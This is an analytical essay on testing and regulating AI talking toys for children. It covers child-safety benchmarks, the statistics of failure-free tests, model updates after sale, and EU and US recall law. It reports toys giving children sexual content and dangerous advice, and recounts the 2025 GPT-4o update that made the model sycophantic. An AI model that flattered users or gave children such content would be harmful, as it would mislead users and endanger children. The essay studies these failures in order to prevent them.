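A laboratory could do much of this by typing questions to the language model, but the toy a child talks to also has a microphone, speech recognition, instructions, filters and sometimes a memory. In *MinorBench*, a test of whether models refuse unsuitable requests from children, the results of six models varied substantially with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. A good score for a model is therefore weak evidence about a toy that uses it, and a bad score is not conclusive because the toy maker's filters might catch the worst replies.

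Testing complete products can also reveal problems that their paperwork doesn't show. For *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, the child-safety testing project KORA opened 11 apps at their default settings and had an AI talk to them as a child would. An AI grader failed 47% of the 1,144 conversations. KORA also checked each app's filters, policies and parental controls, which looked safer than the conversations turned out to be. An assessor who read only a toy's technical file could overestimate its safety in the same way.

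Speech recognition can cause failures that typed tests would miss, as when Miko 3 mistook its own name for that of a shooting game. Dangol and colleagues cite earlier research in which children misunderstood by voice assistants repeated themselves, spoke louder or tried other words, and parents sometimes took over. A good test would play recordings of children of the right ages into the toy's microphone, including mumbled words, background noise and second attempts, and assess what the toy says aloud.

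The test should also use every language in which the maker sells the toy. Arif and colleagues found that a model's English score did not reliably predict its score in other languages, and that replies in Urdu scored significantly lower than those in English, Mandarin or Hindi.

Spoken tests are slow. Three thousand ten-minute conversations take 500 hours, or about three weeks with one toy running day and night. A laboratory could save time by running most of the conversations as text through the toy's own instructions, filters and model, but the maker would have to give it access to them. It could use a smaller number of spoken conversations to look for faults in the speech software.

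### What a clean result proves

Suppose the bear gets through *n* test conversations without a failure. If every conversation has the same chance *p* of failing, and the conversations are independent of each other, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Drug safety specialists use an approximation called the rule of 3 to put an upper limit on the possible rate of a side effect that no patient in a trial has had, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact formula for small medical trials.

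After 3,000 test conversations with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If families own 10,000 of the bears and each bear holds five conversations a day, the test result is still compatible with an average of up to 50 failures in 50,000 conversations every day.

| Conversations without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Average daily failures among 10,000 toys, at the bound |
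|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate, so the true number of failures could be zero. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 150,000 conversations with no failures found, or 25,000 hours of talk at ten minutes each. If the grader notices only 80% of failures, the bound rises to 3/(0.8*n*), which is 0.125% for 3,000 conversations.

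### Why real conversations are not independent

Even though children differ, the calculation would work if a laboratory could draw its test conversations at random from all those that children will have with the bear. But outsiders rarely have records of such conversations. Herlin asks AI companies to share anonymised usage data for this reason in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, which reports KORA's tests of language models.

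Without such data, a laboratory has to make up its own conversations, and many of them will be similar. It might reach 3,000 by holding 30 conversations from each of 100 starting situations. Conversations from the same starting situation tend to have similar results, so they provide less information than unrelated ones. Statisticians often correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of conversations in each group and *ρ* measures how similar the results within a group are. With an illustrative *ρ* of 0.1, the 3,000 conversations would provide as much information as about 770 unrelated ones, and the upper bound would rise from 0.1% to about 0.4%.

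Replies within one conversation are also linked. In tests by Liao and colleagues, the model Qwen3-32B failed in 23% of one-reply conversations. If each further reply had carried the same independent risk, about 84% of seven-reply conversations would have failed, but only 58% did. The failures probably cluster in certain situations. A laboratory should therefore count whole conversations rather than single replies, since 300 conversations of ten replies each are not 3,000 independent tests.

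Failures after sale would cluster too. Since the bears share the same guardrails, a phrase that gets past them in one home will probably work in others, and children copy their friends. If a bear remembers past conversations, one bad conversation can also lead to another. An average of 50 failures a day might mean weeks with few failures, then hundreds in a few days after a trick spreads around schools.

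Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) offer a partial remedy in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimated how likely each test question was to produce a bad reply, and found that the risk from the worst questions grows predictably as the number of questions increases. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That accuracy is impressive for a forecast, but a tenfold error is a wide margin for a children's toy. The method also assumes that the test questions resemble those asked in real use, which a toy laboratory cannot yet show.

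### What child-safety benchmarks have found

Researchers have published several benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on child safety, so a toy laboratory would not have to write all its questions itself. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, June 2025) contains 200 prompts, half for ages 7 to 12 and half for ages 13 to 17. People judged whether each AI reply was safe and rated it from 0 (a firm refusal with an explanation) to 5 (encouragement of the harm).

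They left explicit sexual content out of the younger set because they thought young children were unlikely to raise it. The omission is reasonable in a test of what children ask, but the test would miss a toy that brings up sexual themes itself, as Kumma did.

Larger benchmarks followed, most of them graded by AI.

| Benchmark | Ages | Test material | Models | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
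| Safe-Child-LLM, by Jiao and colleagues | 7–12 and 13–17 | 200 single prompts | 8 | People | 71.5% to 95% of replies safe |
| KIDBench, by Arif and colleagues | 7–11 | 500 questions, plus 100 simulated conversations of five turns | 13 | One AI model | 2.7 to 3.3 out of 5 without any sign of a child; above 3.8 with the age stated |
| CAREBench, by Krishna-Kumar and colleagues | Children in general | 500 single prompts | 7 | Three AI models, checked against parents and a clinician | 2.3% to 58% of replies unacceptable |
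| KORA's model benchmark, reported by Herlin | 7–17 | Simulated conversations on 25 risks | 32 | An AI model | Nearly half of scenarios failed on average |

The scores are not comparable, and some have little relevance to toys. Eight of CAREBench's twelve categories concern people who use AI to exploit children, for instance by impersonating someone the child trusts. The worst overall result, 58% for GPT-5.4, came largely from those categories. The category on emotional dependency is more relevant to toys. GPT-5.5 failed 44% of the prompts in that category, and even Claude Fable 5, the best model overall, failed 17%.

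Herlin reports similar weakness on what KORA calls parasocial attachment, a one-sided emotional bond, where models averaged only 27%. Telling the models the child's age raised their overall scores by an average of 26 points. The toy maker's choice of model also matters. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored nearly 40 points higher than GPT-4o, which Kumma used by default in 2025. Two later OpenAI models scored lower than GPT-5.2, so a maker cannot assume that a newer model is safer.

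These benchmarks test text, so none of them would catch a speech recognition error. Their conversations are also short. Arif and colleagues found that replies often got worse over five turns, mainly because models refused more bluntly and gave less emotional support rather than because they produced more harmful content. Five turns are too few to show whether guardrails would hold for an hour.

Benchmarks now cover emotional dependence, but usually through a single message or a brief exchange. One of KORA's stated limitations is that short conversations miss a bond that builds over weeks. Testing with simulated children avoids exposing real children to bad replies, and *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) uses them to represent four stages of development. However, simulated children can be unconvincing. When three people rated 100 messages from the AI that played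 the child in KIDBench, they considered 70% clearly childlike and 4% not childlike at all.

Few benchmarks include children as young as three. *SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,283 prompts for three age groups, the youngest from birth to six. Cohere Labs' *Talking to a 4-Year-Old* presents 2,312 prompts in 23 languages, alongside a companion app for children aged four to eight. These are probably the best starting points for a toy test, although a laboratory would still have to turn the prompts into speech.

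### Whether any pass mark is defensible for sexual content

Many parents would say that a toy should never produce sexual content, but no test of an open-ended model can prove that it never will. Setting a limit of 0.1% would mean accepting that some children will hear such content, and it is hard to imagine a regulator defending that to those children's parents.

But safety law already accepts some remaining risk. The GPSR allows the minimum risks compatible with a product's use. Toy standards similarly require a bear's button eye to survive a pull of a set force, even though a harder pull might tear it off. The maker could remove this risk by embroidering the eyes, but the law does not require it.

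The comparison is fair as a matter of law, but a dialogue test has no known margin of safety. Testers can build one into a pull test by using more force than a small child is likely to exert. They can make a dialogue test harder by asking provocative questions, but nobody knows how much harder these are than ordinary play. The benefit of the bear's unscripted talk also has to justify the risk, and that benefit to a three-year-old is much less certain than the benefit of a medicine to a patient.

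A standard could require zero failures in a fixed number of conversations instead of setting a tolerated failure rate. The number could rise with the severity of the harm, for example from 3,000 for minor scares to 30,000 for graphic sexual content. Some risk would remain, and the committee should publish the upper bound on the failure rate that its number implies. But makers would have a clear rule, and a toy would fail if it produced any sexual content during the test. For the youngest children, a committee could reasonably make the test so demanding that only toys with limited conversation are likely to pass.

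### Toys that are easier to test

A scripted toy is much easier to test. Hello Barbie had roughly 8,000 lines, which one person could check in about 67 hours at half a minute per line. If none of the lines is sexual, the toy cannot say anything sexual unless someone changes its software or recordings.

A scripted toy can still use a harmless line at the wrong moment, such as "Great idea!" when a child suggests drinking something from under the sink. Testers would need to check how the toy matches its lines to what a child says, but they would know everything it could say.

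A maker could also let a language model interpret the child's words and then choose a reply from an approved list. The toy would correctly interpret more of what children say than Hello Barbie could, and the model's randomness would affect only which approved line the child hears.

A closed-topic toy gives the model more freedom. It might compose new sentences about dinosaurs and give a fixed reply to everything else. Testers could then focus on trying to lead it off the subject. This design reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the 3/*n* limit would still apply and a dinosaur story can become too violent for a small child.

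Limiting conversation length would also help. If a toy cleared its memory after every ten exchanges, a laboratory could test the longest conversation a child could have with it. Miko 3's poor memory seems to have had a similar effect by accident. Clearing the memory would also make emotional dependence less likely, although it would make the toy harder to advertise as a best friend.

These limits make a toy less responsive, and responsiveness is much of what makers are selling. Ten American parents interviewed for *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues, 2026) saw AI's responsiveness and adaptability as both useful and worrying. There may be a trade-off between lively conversation and suitability for children. Across 47 models, Xing and colleagues found that those scoring higher for interactivity tended to score lower for age-appropriateness,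 with a moderate correlation of −0.48.

A limited toy may also misunderstand children more often, which could lead them to provoke it in the way Dangol and colleagues saw. Provoking a fully scripted toy could at worst produce an approved line that doesn't fit.

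## When the toy changes after it is sold

A test result holds only for the version of a toy the laboratory tested. A conventional teddy bear changes little in the year after it is sold, apart from wear. Over the same period, an AI bear may get a different language model while its fur and loudspeaker stay the same, and the family might learn of the change only from what the bear says.

### Four sources of change

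The toy maker can update the software in the bear or its app. New speech recognition might fix an error like the one that made Miko 3 confuse its own name with a shooting game, or cause a new one. The maker plans these updates, so it knows when they happen.

New instructions or filters take effect faster, because the maker can edit them on its server and every bear will use the new version almost at once. The maker knows about its own edits, though an employee who rewords a line to make the bear more cheerful may not think of it as a safety change. The model supplier may also run its own filters and adjust them without the maker noticing.

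A toy maker can easily fail to notice that the AI model its toy uses has changed. Suppliers often offer dated versions, which stay the same until the supplier retires them, and general names, which the supplier can switch to a newer version at any time. A toy bear that connects through a general name can get a new model without anyone at the toy company doing anything.

The bear changes as it stores memories of a particular child, even if no one decides to release a new version. After six months, two bears from the same production line may answer the same question differently because each has stored different conversations. The maker knows the memory exists but can't easily see its effects without reading what children have said, which privacy law restricts.

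### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A model's behaviour can change noticeably within days. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model became markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

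The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also saw cases where the model's memory of a user made the problem worse, but it had no evidence that memory does so in general.

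The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process included no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update anyway. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

This account is strong evidence that even a large AI company can miss a change in its own model, and a toy maker with a few engineers is unlikely to do better. It concerns ChatGPT, however, and doesn't show that any toy changed that weekend. A toy using a fixed, dated version of the model would probably have stayed the same. The failure also resembled one of the dialogue hazards, since OpenAI named emotional over-reliance among its safety concerns. A four-year-old may believe constant flattery that an adult may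 find irritating.

KORA's child-safety benchmark also found large differences between OpenAI's models, and the newer ones were not always safer. But it compared models with different names. Outsiders have a harder time measuring changes to a model that keeps the same name, because they may not know when to repeat the test.

### A new model in an old bear

Suppose the company in Shenzhen starts selling its bear in the EU and the United States in September 2030, after a notified body has certified it for the EU. A year later the model supplier replaces the language model without telling the company. With the new model, the bear tells better stories but is also more likely to explain how to strike a match. By then 10,000 bears are in children's homes, and the company is still making more.

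The GPSR's test for substantial modification does not apply to toys, although the new model would probably meet it. Under Article 13 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), a modification "by physical or digital means" is substantial if it affects safety, was not foreseen in the original risk assessment, and creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or raises the risk. Changes that consumers make for their own use do not count. Article 2 excludes products with their own harmonised EU law, such as toys, from the group of rules that includes Article 13. Even for other products, the test is used only to decide when someone other than the manufacturer takes on a manufacturer's duties.

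Article 6 of the GPSR, which refers to evolving and learning functions, can still apply where toy law leaves a gap. It would help an authority judge the bear by how it talks now, not only by how it talked in the laboratory. The reference to evolving and learning functions fits the bear's memory particularly well, since the memory develops as the child uses the toy. But Article 6 only lists factors to consider when assessing safety, so it does not require anyone to retest the bear.

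### The manufacturer's continuing duties

Article 12 of the European Union's TSR has its own test for substantial modification. A physical or digital change is substantial if the manufacturer had not foreseen or planned it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The switch to the new model meets this test, but the model's supplier would take on a manufacturer's duties only if it also made the modified toy available on the market. The supplier probably would not have those duties, because it supplies the model and not the toy. A parent who chose a different model through a web page, as Kumma's owners could, would not become a manufacturer either, because Article 12 exempts consumers. The company that offered the choice should have assessed every model it made available.

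The toy company therefore remains responsible, and its other duties do not depend on whether the change is "substantial". Under Article 5(3), toys must meet the safety requirements throughout their foreseeable period of use. The company would have a weak argument that this rule covers only wear, such as a seam that splits after six months, and not changes on another company's server. The wording has no such limit, and the company chose to make a bear whose speech depends on that server. The Toy Safety Directive has a similar rule, so the same reasoning applies to toys on sale today.

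The company may not be excused because it never noticed the new model. Article 7(4) of the TSR requires manufacturers to test samples of toys already on the market when the risks make this appropriate. Testing seems clearly appropriate for a talking toy whose model can change at any time. Once the company has reason to believe that the bears no longer comply, it must immediately correct, withdraw or recall them.

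The certificate also requires the company to tell the notified body about any modification that "may affect" the bear's compliance or the certificate's conditions, and the body must approve it as an addition to the certificate. A new language model clearly meets this low threshold. The TSR requires a review of the certificate whenever necessary, in particular when a toy's components change. "Whenever necessary" is wide enough to cover a change to a model on a remote server, though the company might argue that such a model is not a component.

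These certification rules work best for bears the company has not yet sold. It is unclear whether the rules also require approval for a change to the 10,000 bears in homes, since those have already reached the market. For those bears, an authority would do better to rely on Article 5(3) and the duty to correct unsafe toys. If the company had assessed the bear itself, without a notified body, it would have to tell someone outside the company about the new model only if it had reason to think the bear was unsafe.

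### The AI Act's test and its exemption for planned changes

If the bear's chatbot is high-risk, the AI Act will also apply. Under the Act, a change is a substantial modification if it was not foreseen or planned in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose corporate members include Apple and Microsoft, discusses a similar case. A vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside a tool that ranks job applicants, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends largely on which changes the original assessment anticipated. The paper also lists revised system prompts and replaced guardrails among the changes that could affect compliance, so a toy company can't assume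 that only a new model matters.

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if nobody intends to distribute the modified system further, according to myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, which reproduces the provision. The rule therefore seems to cover the bears in children's homes, which the TSR's certification rules may not. The company might dispute this because the provision refers to continued use by a "deployer", a term that excludes people who use AI privately. CERRE points to Commission guidance on product law under which a company does not have to repeat tests on unaffected aspects when it reassesses a modified product. The company could therefore keep its results for the seams and battery and repeat the conversation tests.

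The exemption in Article 43(4) covers AI systems that keep learning after sale. Changes to these systems do not count as substantial if the company determined them in advance and described them in its technical documentation. Recital 128 describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" and adds that the company must have assessed the changes as part of the conformity assessment. A toy bear's memory could qualify if the company had set limits on what the bear stores and tested it with a full memory.

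Replacing the model with a new one from the supplier does not count as learning in this sense. The Act's basic definition leaves out planned changes, so a company could still try to show that it had planned the replacement, though the company in this example had not. A line in the technical file such as "the model may change" should not be enough, since it would exempt every future model, however unsafe.

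The toy company would probably still have to act. A third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take over the duties of its provider, the company legally responsible for it, and one could argue that the model supplier has done so. But under the Act, a product's manufacturer is generally the provider of a safety component sold under the manufacturer's name. The supplier could also say that it changed only its own model. CERRE finds that the Act largely lacks rules on how companies should notify each other about modifications, so the company responsible for the new assessment may learn late that it needs one.

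The rules could also discourage improvements to older toys. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, toy models already on sale before August 2028 are exempt from the high-risk rules only while their design stays much the same. Installing a new language model would probably end the exemption, so a company with an older toy bear would have a reason to keep an outdated language model even when a safer one was available.

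### Retesting after a material change in the United States

Congress required the Consumer Product Safety Commission to ensure that companies retest children's products after a "material change". PocketLaw's *Material change* reproduces the main requirement of the resulting rule, 16 CFR part 1107. A company must send new samples to an outside laboratory and issue a new certificate if it knows, or should know, that a change could affect the product's ability to comply with the "applicable children's product safety rules".

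Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), even a different part from the same supplier can be a material change, so a company that switched to a new type of button eye might have to retest the bear for lead or small parts. Replacing the language model could change the bear far more, but no federal safety rule covers what a toy says. The replacement would require a retest only if it had a side effect that a rule does cover, such as making the bear louder than the toy standard allows.

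The Code of Federal Regulations requires the company to examine the design "as received or assembled by the consumer" to work out which safety rules apply. This wording suits a bear that stays the same after it is sold better than one that changes a year later. If ASTM added a requirement about dangerous advice to its toy standard, a new AI model could count as a material change for bears still in production, but the CPSC might have to amend the rule to cover bears already in homes.

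| Rule | Does the new model trigger it? | Who must act | What they must redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPSR test for substantial modification | No, because it does not apply to toys | Nobody | Nothing |
| TSR duties during the toy's period of use | Yes | The toy company | The safety assessment and technical file, plus any correction the bears need |
| TSR certificate | Yes, at least for bears not yet sold | The toy company and the notified body | The examination of the bear's speech, for an addition to the certificate |
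| AI Act | Yes, if the chatbot is high-risk and the new model affects compliance | Probably the toy company | The conformity assessment, except for unaffected aspects |
| US material change rule | No, unless the bear might breach an existing rule | Nobody, in most cases | Nothing, in most cases |

### Approving a change plan in advance

American regulators faced a similar problem with medical software, whose makers often want to retrain it on new data. Normally, a significant change to a medical device needs a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 2022, federal law has expressly allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device.

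Such a plan describes the changes the company expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that looks for strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The company would commit to testing each version on scans kept out of training, and to releasing only versions that reached a stated accuracy. If a new version stays within the plan and passes the tests, the company can release it without another application. A change outside the plan, such as looking for tumours as well, may need one.

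A toy company could write a plan like this for its bear. The plan could cap the bear's memory and allow new wording in the instructions, stricter filters and later versions of the same model, provided that each change passed a fixed set of test conversations at every age setting. The AI Act appears to allow such plans. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital AI system whose update would probably not be a substantial modification because a plan had covered it.

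In the same example, the hospital's system estimates how risky an operation will be, and the update makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But other hospital systems that use its scores may perform worse because nobody tested them with the new scores. A toy could fail in a similar way if its filter was trained to catch the old model's typical bad answers and the new model phrased them differently. A change plan for a toy would need to include tests of the model, instructions, filters and speech software together.

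The approach used for medical devices suits some toys better than others. Stroke software has a narrow task, and doctors can establish the right answer for each test scan. A toy bear that holds open-ended conversations can't be checked against a set of right answers, and there is no agreed test for emotional dependence. The maker of a medical device also usually controls its software, whereas a toy company may be unable to describe its supplier's next model, let alone assess it. A plan would therefore work well for a bear that only talks about dinosaurs, and reasonably well for changes to an open-ended bear's filters. For a new model, a fresh examination seems safer.

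Someone also has to approve the plan. In the EU, a notified body could approve it, but the TSR has no explicit exemption for planned changes, so the body might still have to approve each change that may affect safety. In the United States, Congress would have to create a role like the FDA's for toys or give that role to private laboratories.

### Fixed versions, regression tests and notices

The simplest way to prevent unexpected changes in the toy is for the company to use a fixed, dated version of the model and change it only after testing. This costs little at first, but the bear keeps the old model's faults. A company that had stayed with GPT-4o would have missed the large improvement that KORA measured in GPT-5.2. Suppliers also retire old versions, so a bear that lasts five years may still be in use after its model is withdrawn. The company could avoid this by running an openly available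 model on its own servers, but it would have to pay for the servers and do without the supplier's monitoring.

Regression tests check whether a new version does worse than the old one on the same questions. They are good at finding large changes. If the failure rate rises from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the number of independent conversations needed with each version, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly:

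*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Detecting a rise in harmful replies from 1% to 3% of conversations takes about 770 conversations with each version. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500, even though it would double the number of children who hear a harmful reply. A large company can afford this if the conversations are typed, but the cost grows with each update. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and a toy company that adopted them all would have had to run the tests five times, besides checking its own edits.

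A test that compares each version only with the one before can also miss small declines. If five updates in a row each raised the failure rate by 20%, the final rate would be about two and a half times the original. The company should therefore compare every new version with the one that the notified body approved. CERRE suggests a similar safeguard for the AI Act, a periodic check on whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification, but warns that this would raise companies' costs.

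Regression tests find only the faults that someone thought to measure, as OpenAI's experience with sycophancy shows. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over concerns about behaviour even when the metrics look good. A toy company could give a few experienced testers the power to stop an update.

None of this helps if the toy company does not know that the model has changed. The company could ask the bear the same few hundred questions every night and compare the answers, which would be cheap but would miss subtle changes. Requiring suppliers to give notice would be more reliable. Toy companies can ask for notice in their contracts, but a small company that signed up with an email address and a credit card has little bargaining power, so the law would probably have to require it. The duty should cover every change to a model's behaviour, because a supplier that had to report only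 important changes might not have reported the GPT-4o update. Toy companies would then receive many notices, most of them about changes that make no difference to a toy.

Both notice periods and tests before release can delay urgent fixes. OpenAI changed its system prompt within hours of recognising the problem, and a 30-day notice period would have left users with the faulty model for a month. A sensible rule would let companies return to an approved version immediately. It could also let them tighten a filter immediately, provided they tested it soon afterwards, because stricter filters can be dangerous too. A filter that blocks every mention of pills would stop the bear from telling a child where to find them, but it might also stop the bear from telling a child who has just swallowed some to get help.

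## Recalls and other ways to stop a talking toy

A company that controls a toy's replies from its own server can fix them or switch off the toy's voice remotely. Recall law is designed for the slower work of getting thousands of products out of people's homes.

CPSC's *CHE-US Recalls Magnetic Robot Toys* describes a typical recall. On 19 November 2026, a Chinese seller recalled about 101,282 robot-shaped stick figures with a small magnet in each hand and foot. The magnets could come loose, and a child who swallowed them might suffer a blocked or perforated intestine. The figures violated the mandatory toy standard, so the agency didn't need to prove that they were defective, and the recall went ahead even though nobody had reported an injury. To get a full refund, owners had to email the seller a photo of the toys in the trash.

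A laboratory can find a loose magnet in any sample of a toy, and throwing the magnet away removes the hazard. If GoLabs recalled its panda for explaining how to strike a match, the company would first have to work out how often the panda did this and whether the current version still did. But unlike a seller of magnets, GoLabs might be able to repair every connected panda within an hour.

### How a recall works in the EU

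Suppose the bear from Shenzhen is on sale in the EU and starts telling children how to strike a match. The manufacturer has to act first. Under the Toy Safety Directive, it must correct, withdraw or recall the bear. If the bear presents a risk, the manufacturer must also immediately tell the authorities in every member state where it sold the toy.

The European Union's GPSR adds a duty to report accidents, and this duty applies to toys. The manufacturer must notify the authorities "without undue delay" after learning of an accident that caused death or serious harm to health, even if temporary. Article 20 refers to an accident "caused by" a product but defines the duty by occurrences "associated with" its use. The second phrase is looser, so a burn from a match would probably count if the bear had explained how to strike it. A diagnosed anxiety disorder might count too, because the article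 includes illnesses. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its responsible person inside the EU must make sure the report is filed.

If the manufacturer does nothing, a market surveillance authority can evaluate the bear and order the manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall it within a reasonable period. If the manufacturer refuses, the authority can recall the bear in its own country and must inform the Commission and the other member states. The recall counts as justified if none of them objects within three months.

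The authority can act before a child is hurt. Anyone can report a risky product through the Commission's Safety Gate Portal, and the Commission must consider the report and, where appropriate, pass it to the countries concerned. A European consumer group could submit test results like PIRG's.

Authorities also use Safety Gate to warn each other about products that present a serious risk. A country has four working days after a corrective measure to submit an alert, and the Commission has up to four more to check it and send it on. So the rest of Europe might hear about the bear a week and a half after the first country acted.

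Online marketplaces have a shorter deadline and must remove a listing for a dangerous toy within two working days of an authority's order. The order can also cover identical listings, but only if automated tools can find them without the marketplace having to make its own assessment. Such a search could miss the same toy sold under a new brand name.

Companies and marketplaces must then use the customer data they already hold to directly contact every affected buyer they can identify. The wording fits toys poorly, because Article 35 refers to manufacturers' duties in articles that do not apply to toys. But lawmakers did not list the recall chapter among those that exclude toys, so they probably wanted toy owners to receive these notices.

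A written notice must have the headline "Product safety recall" and describe the hazard without playing it down. It may not use expressions such as "voluntary" or "in rare situations", or mention that nobody has reported an accident. The American notice for the magnetic figures, which lists injuries as "None reported", would break the last rule. The bear's manufacturer would have more trouble with the ban on "in rare situations", since a harmful reply may really be rare, but it could still say what kind of reply the testers heard.

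Finally, the company must normally let the owner choose between at least two of repair, replacement and refund. The refund must be at least the price the owner paid. A replacement bear would be useless if it ran on the same language model with the same guardrails, so the owner would in practice be choosing between a software repair and a refund. The company may offer only one remedy if the others are impossible or disproportionately expensive. But if it doesn't finish a repair within a reasonable time and without significant inconvenience to the owner, the owner is entitled to a refund.

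A company could try to avoid the recall procedure by quietly fixing the bear on its server. The GPSR defines a recall as a measure "aimed at achieving the return" of a product, and adding a filter doesn't involve returning the toy. On a strict reading, the company would not have to send a recall notice or offer a refund, and parents might never learn what their child had been hearing. However, the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, (EU) 2019/1020, lets an authority require a company to alert the people at risk, whether or not any toys are returned.

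### How a recall works in the United States

Section 15 of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires companies to report "immediately", which the CPSC's rules define as within 24 hours of having the necessary information. A company that is unsure whether it must report may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. A retailer that stopped selling the GoLabs panda because the toy gave directions for striking a match might have had to report it, though the CPSC, given its narrow view of its powers, may not have acted on the report.

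After a report, the company and CPSC staff usually negotiate a recall. Under the agency's Fast Track programme, staff make no preliminary finding of a hazard if the company is ready to begin the recall within 20 working days. This could suit an AI toy's manufacturer, because it could correct the toy's guardrails without a ruling on whether speech can be a defect. The drawback is that the question would remain unresolved for the next case.

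The CPSC has much more trouble when a company refuses to recall a product. The agency must offer the company a hearing before it can order a recall, and the company can then challenge the order in court. In July 2021, the agency began a case against Amazon over products that included faulty carbon monoxide detectors and flammable children's sleepwear. It issued its final order three and a half years later, in January 2025, holding that Amazon was legally a distributor of goods it stored and shipped for other sellers. Amazon sued two months after that. If a case over the bear took as long, the toy might have stopped using the language model at issue long before the commissioners ruled.

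The CPSC can move faster by asking a federal court for an injunction or by warning the public itself. But section 6(b) of the Act normally requires the agency to give a company 15 days' notice before publishing information that identifies its product. The agency can shorten this period to protect public health and safety. The requirement does not apply when the agency has reasonable cause to believe that a product violates a safety rule, so it could name the magnetic figures at once. No safety rule covers what a toy says, so the agency would normally have to give the bear's manufacturer notice before naming the bear.

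A refund ordered under section 15 can be smaller than in the EU, because the CPSC may allow a deduction for use once the owner has had the product for a year. Companies recalling toys in the US also often ask owners to destroy them. In CPSC's *Montessori Baby Toy Sets Recalled* (2026), owners had to cut the silicone strings off a teether, write "DESTROYED" on it and send a photo to receive $5.40. This kind of proof wouldn't work for a software update, because a photo of a talking bear wouldn't show whether its owner had installed it.

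### Cayla and the ENOX watch

Authorities have removed children's products over nonphysical hazards. In February 2017, Germany's telecommunications regulator, the Federal Network Agency, banned My Friend Cayla, a doll that answered children's questions through a phone app and the internet. Anyone within Bluetooth range could connect to Cayla without a password, then listen to the child or speak through the doll.

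The agency used section 90 of Germany's Telecommunications Act, which banned transmitters that look like everyday objects and can secretly record people. The ban covered possession as well as sale, so a family that kept the doll was breaking the law. The agency told parents to destroy it but said it did not intend to pursue them.

The second case began in Iceland, which takes part in the EU's Safety Gate alert system without being a member state. In early 2019 it ordered a recall of the Safe-KID-One, a children's smartwatch from the German company ENOX. The watch's app sent data without encryption, and a stranger could use the poorly secured server to find the child or make the watch call any number. The alert listed the risk as serious and cited the Radio Equipment Directive. ENOX disputed the findings and said the watch had passed a German test the year before.

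Neither authority had to show that a child had been harmed, which is encouraging for anyone who wants action on dialogue hazards. But each had a rule that closely fitted the fault. Cayla was a disguised transmitter regardless of what it said, and the watch was dangerous because a stranger could reach the child through it.

The same rules might still remove some AI toys for a different fault. Daily Voice reports that in PIRG's 2026 tests, Curio's Grok and the Ropet Kamomo listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on. A regulator could investigate that as a recording problem without deciding whether speech can damage health. This approach would miss a toy that records only while the child holds a button but then gives a dangerous answer.

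As of early December 2026, there is no known official recall or Safety Gate alert in the EU or the United States based on what an AI toy said. Safety Gate publishes thousands of alerts a year, so the press could have missed one. But the most widely reported cases led to no official recall or alert, and companies dealt with those toys themselves.

### What happened to Kumma and the Alilo bunny

PIRG published its first tests of AI toys on 13 November 2025. A day later, OpenAI suspended FoloToy, the maker of the Kumma bear, for violating its policies, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. OpenAI did not disclose the terms of the suspension. FoloToy told PIRG that it would take Kumma off the market for a safety audit.

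The bear was back on sale by 27 November. A photo caption in The Star's *An AI toy bear speaks of sex, knives and pills* says it returned "after a recall", which is misleading. FoloToy stopped selling the bear, which in EU terms is a withdrawal, and there is no sign that it asked families to send their bears back. No regulator had to approve the bear's return to sale.

OpenAI acted faster than either recall system could have, but it is unclear how its decision to cut off access affected the bears children already had. Kumma's owners could choose another company's model, so some bears could have kept talking and giving dangerous advice.

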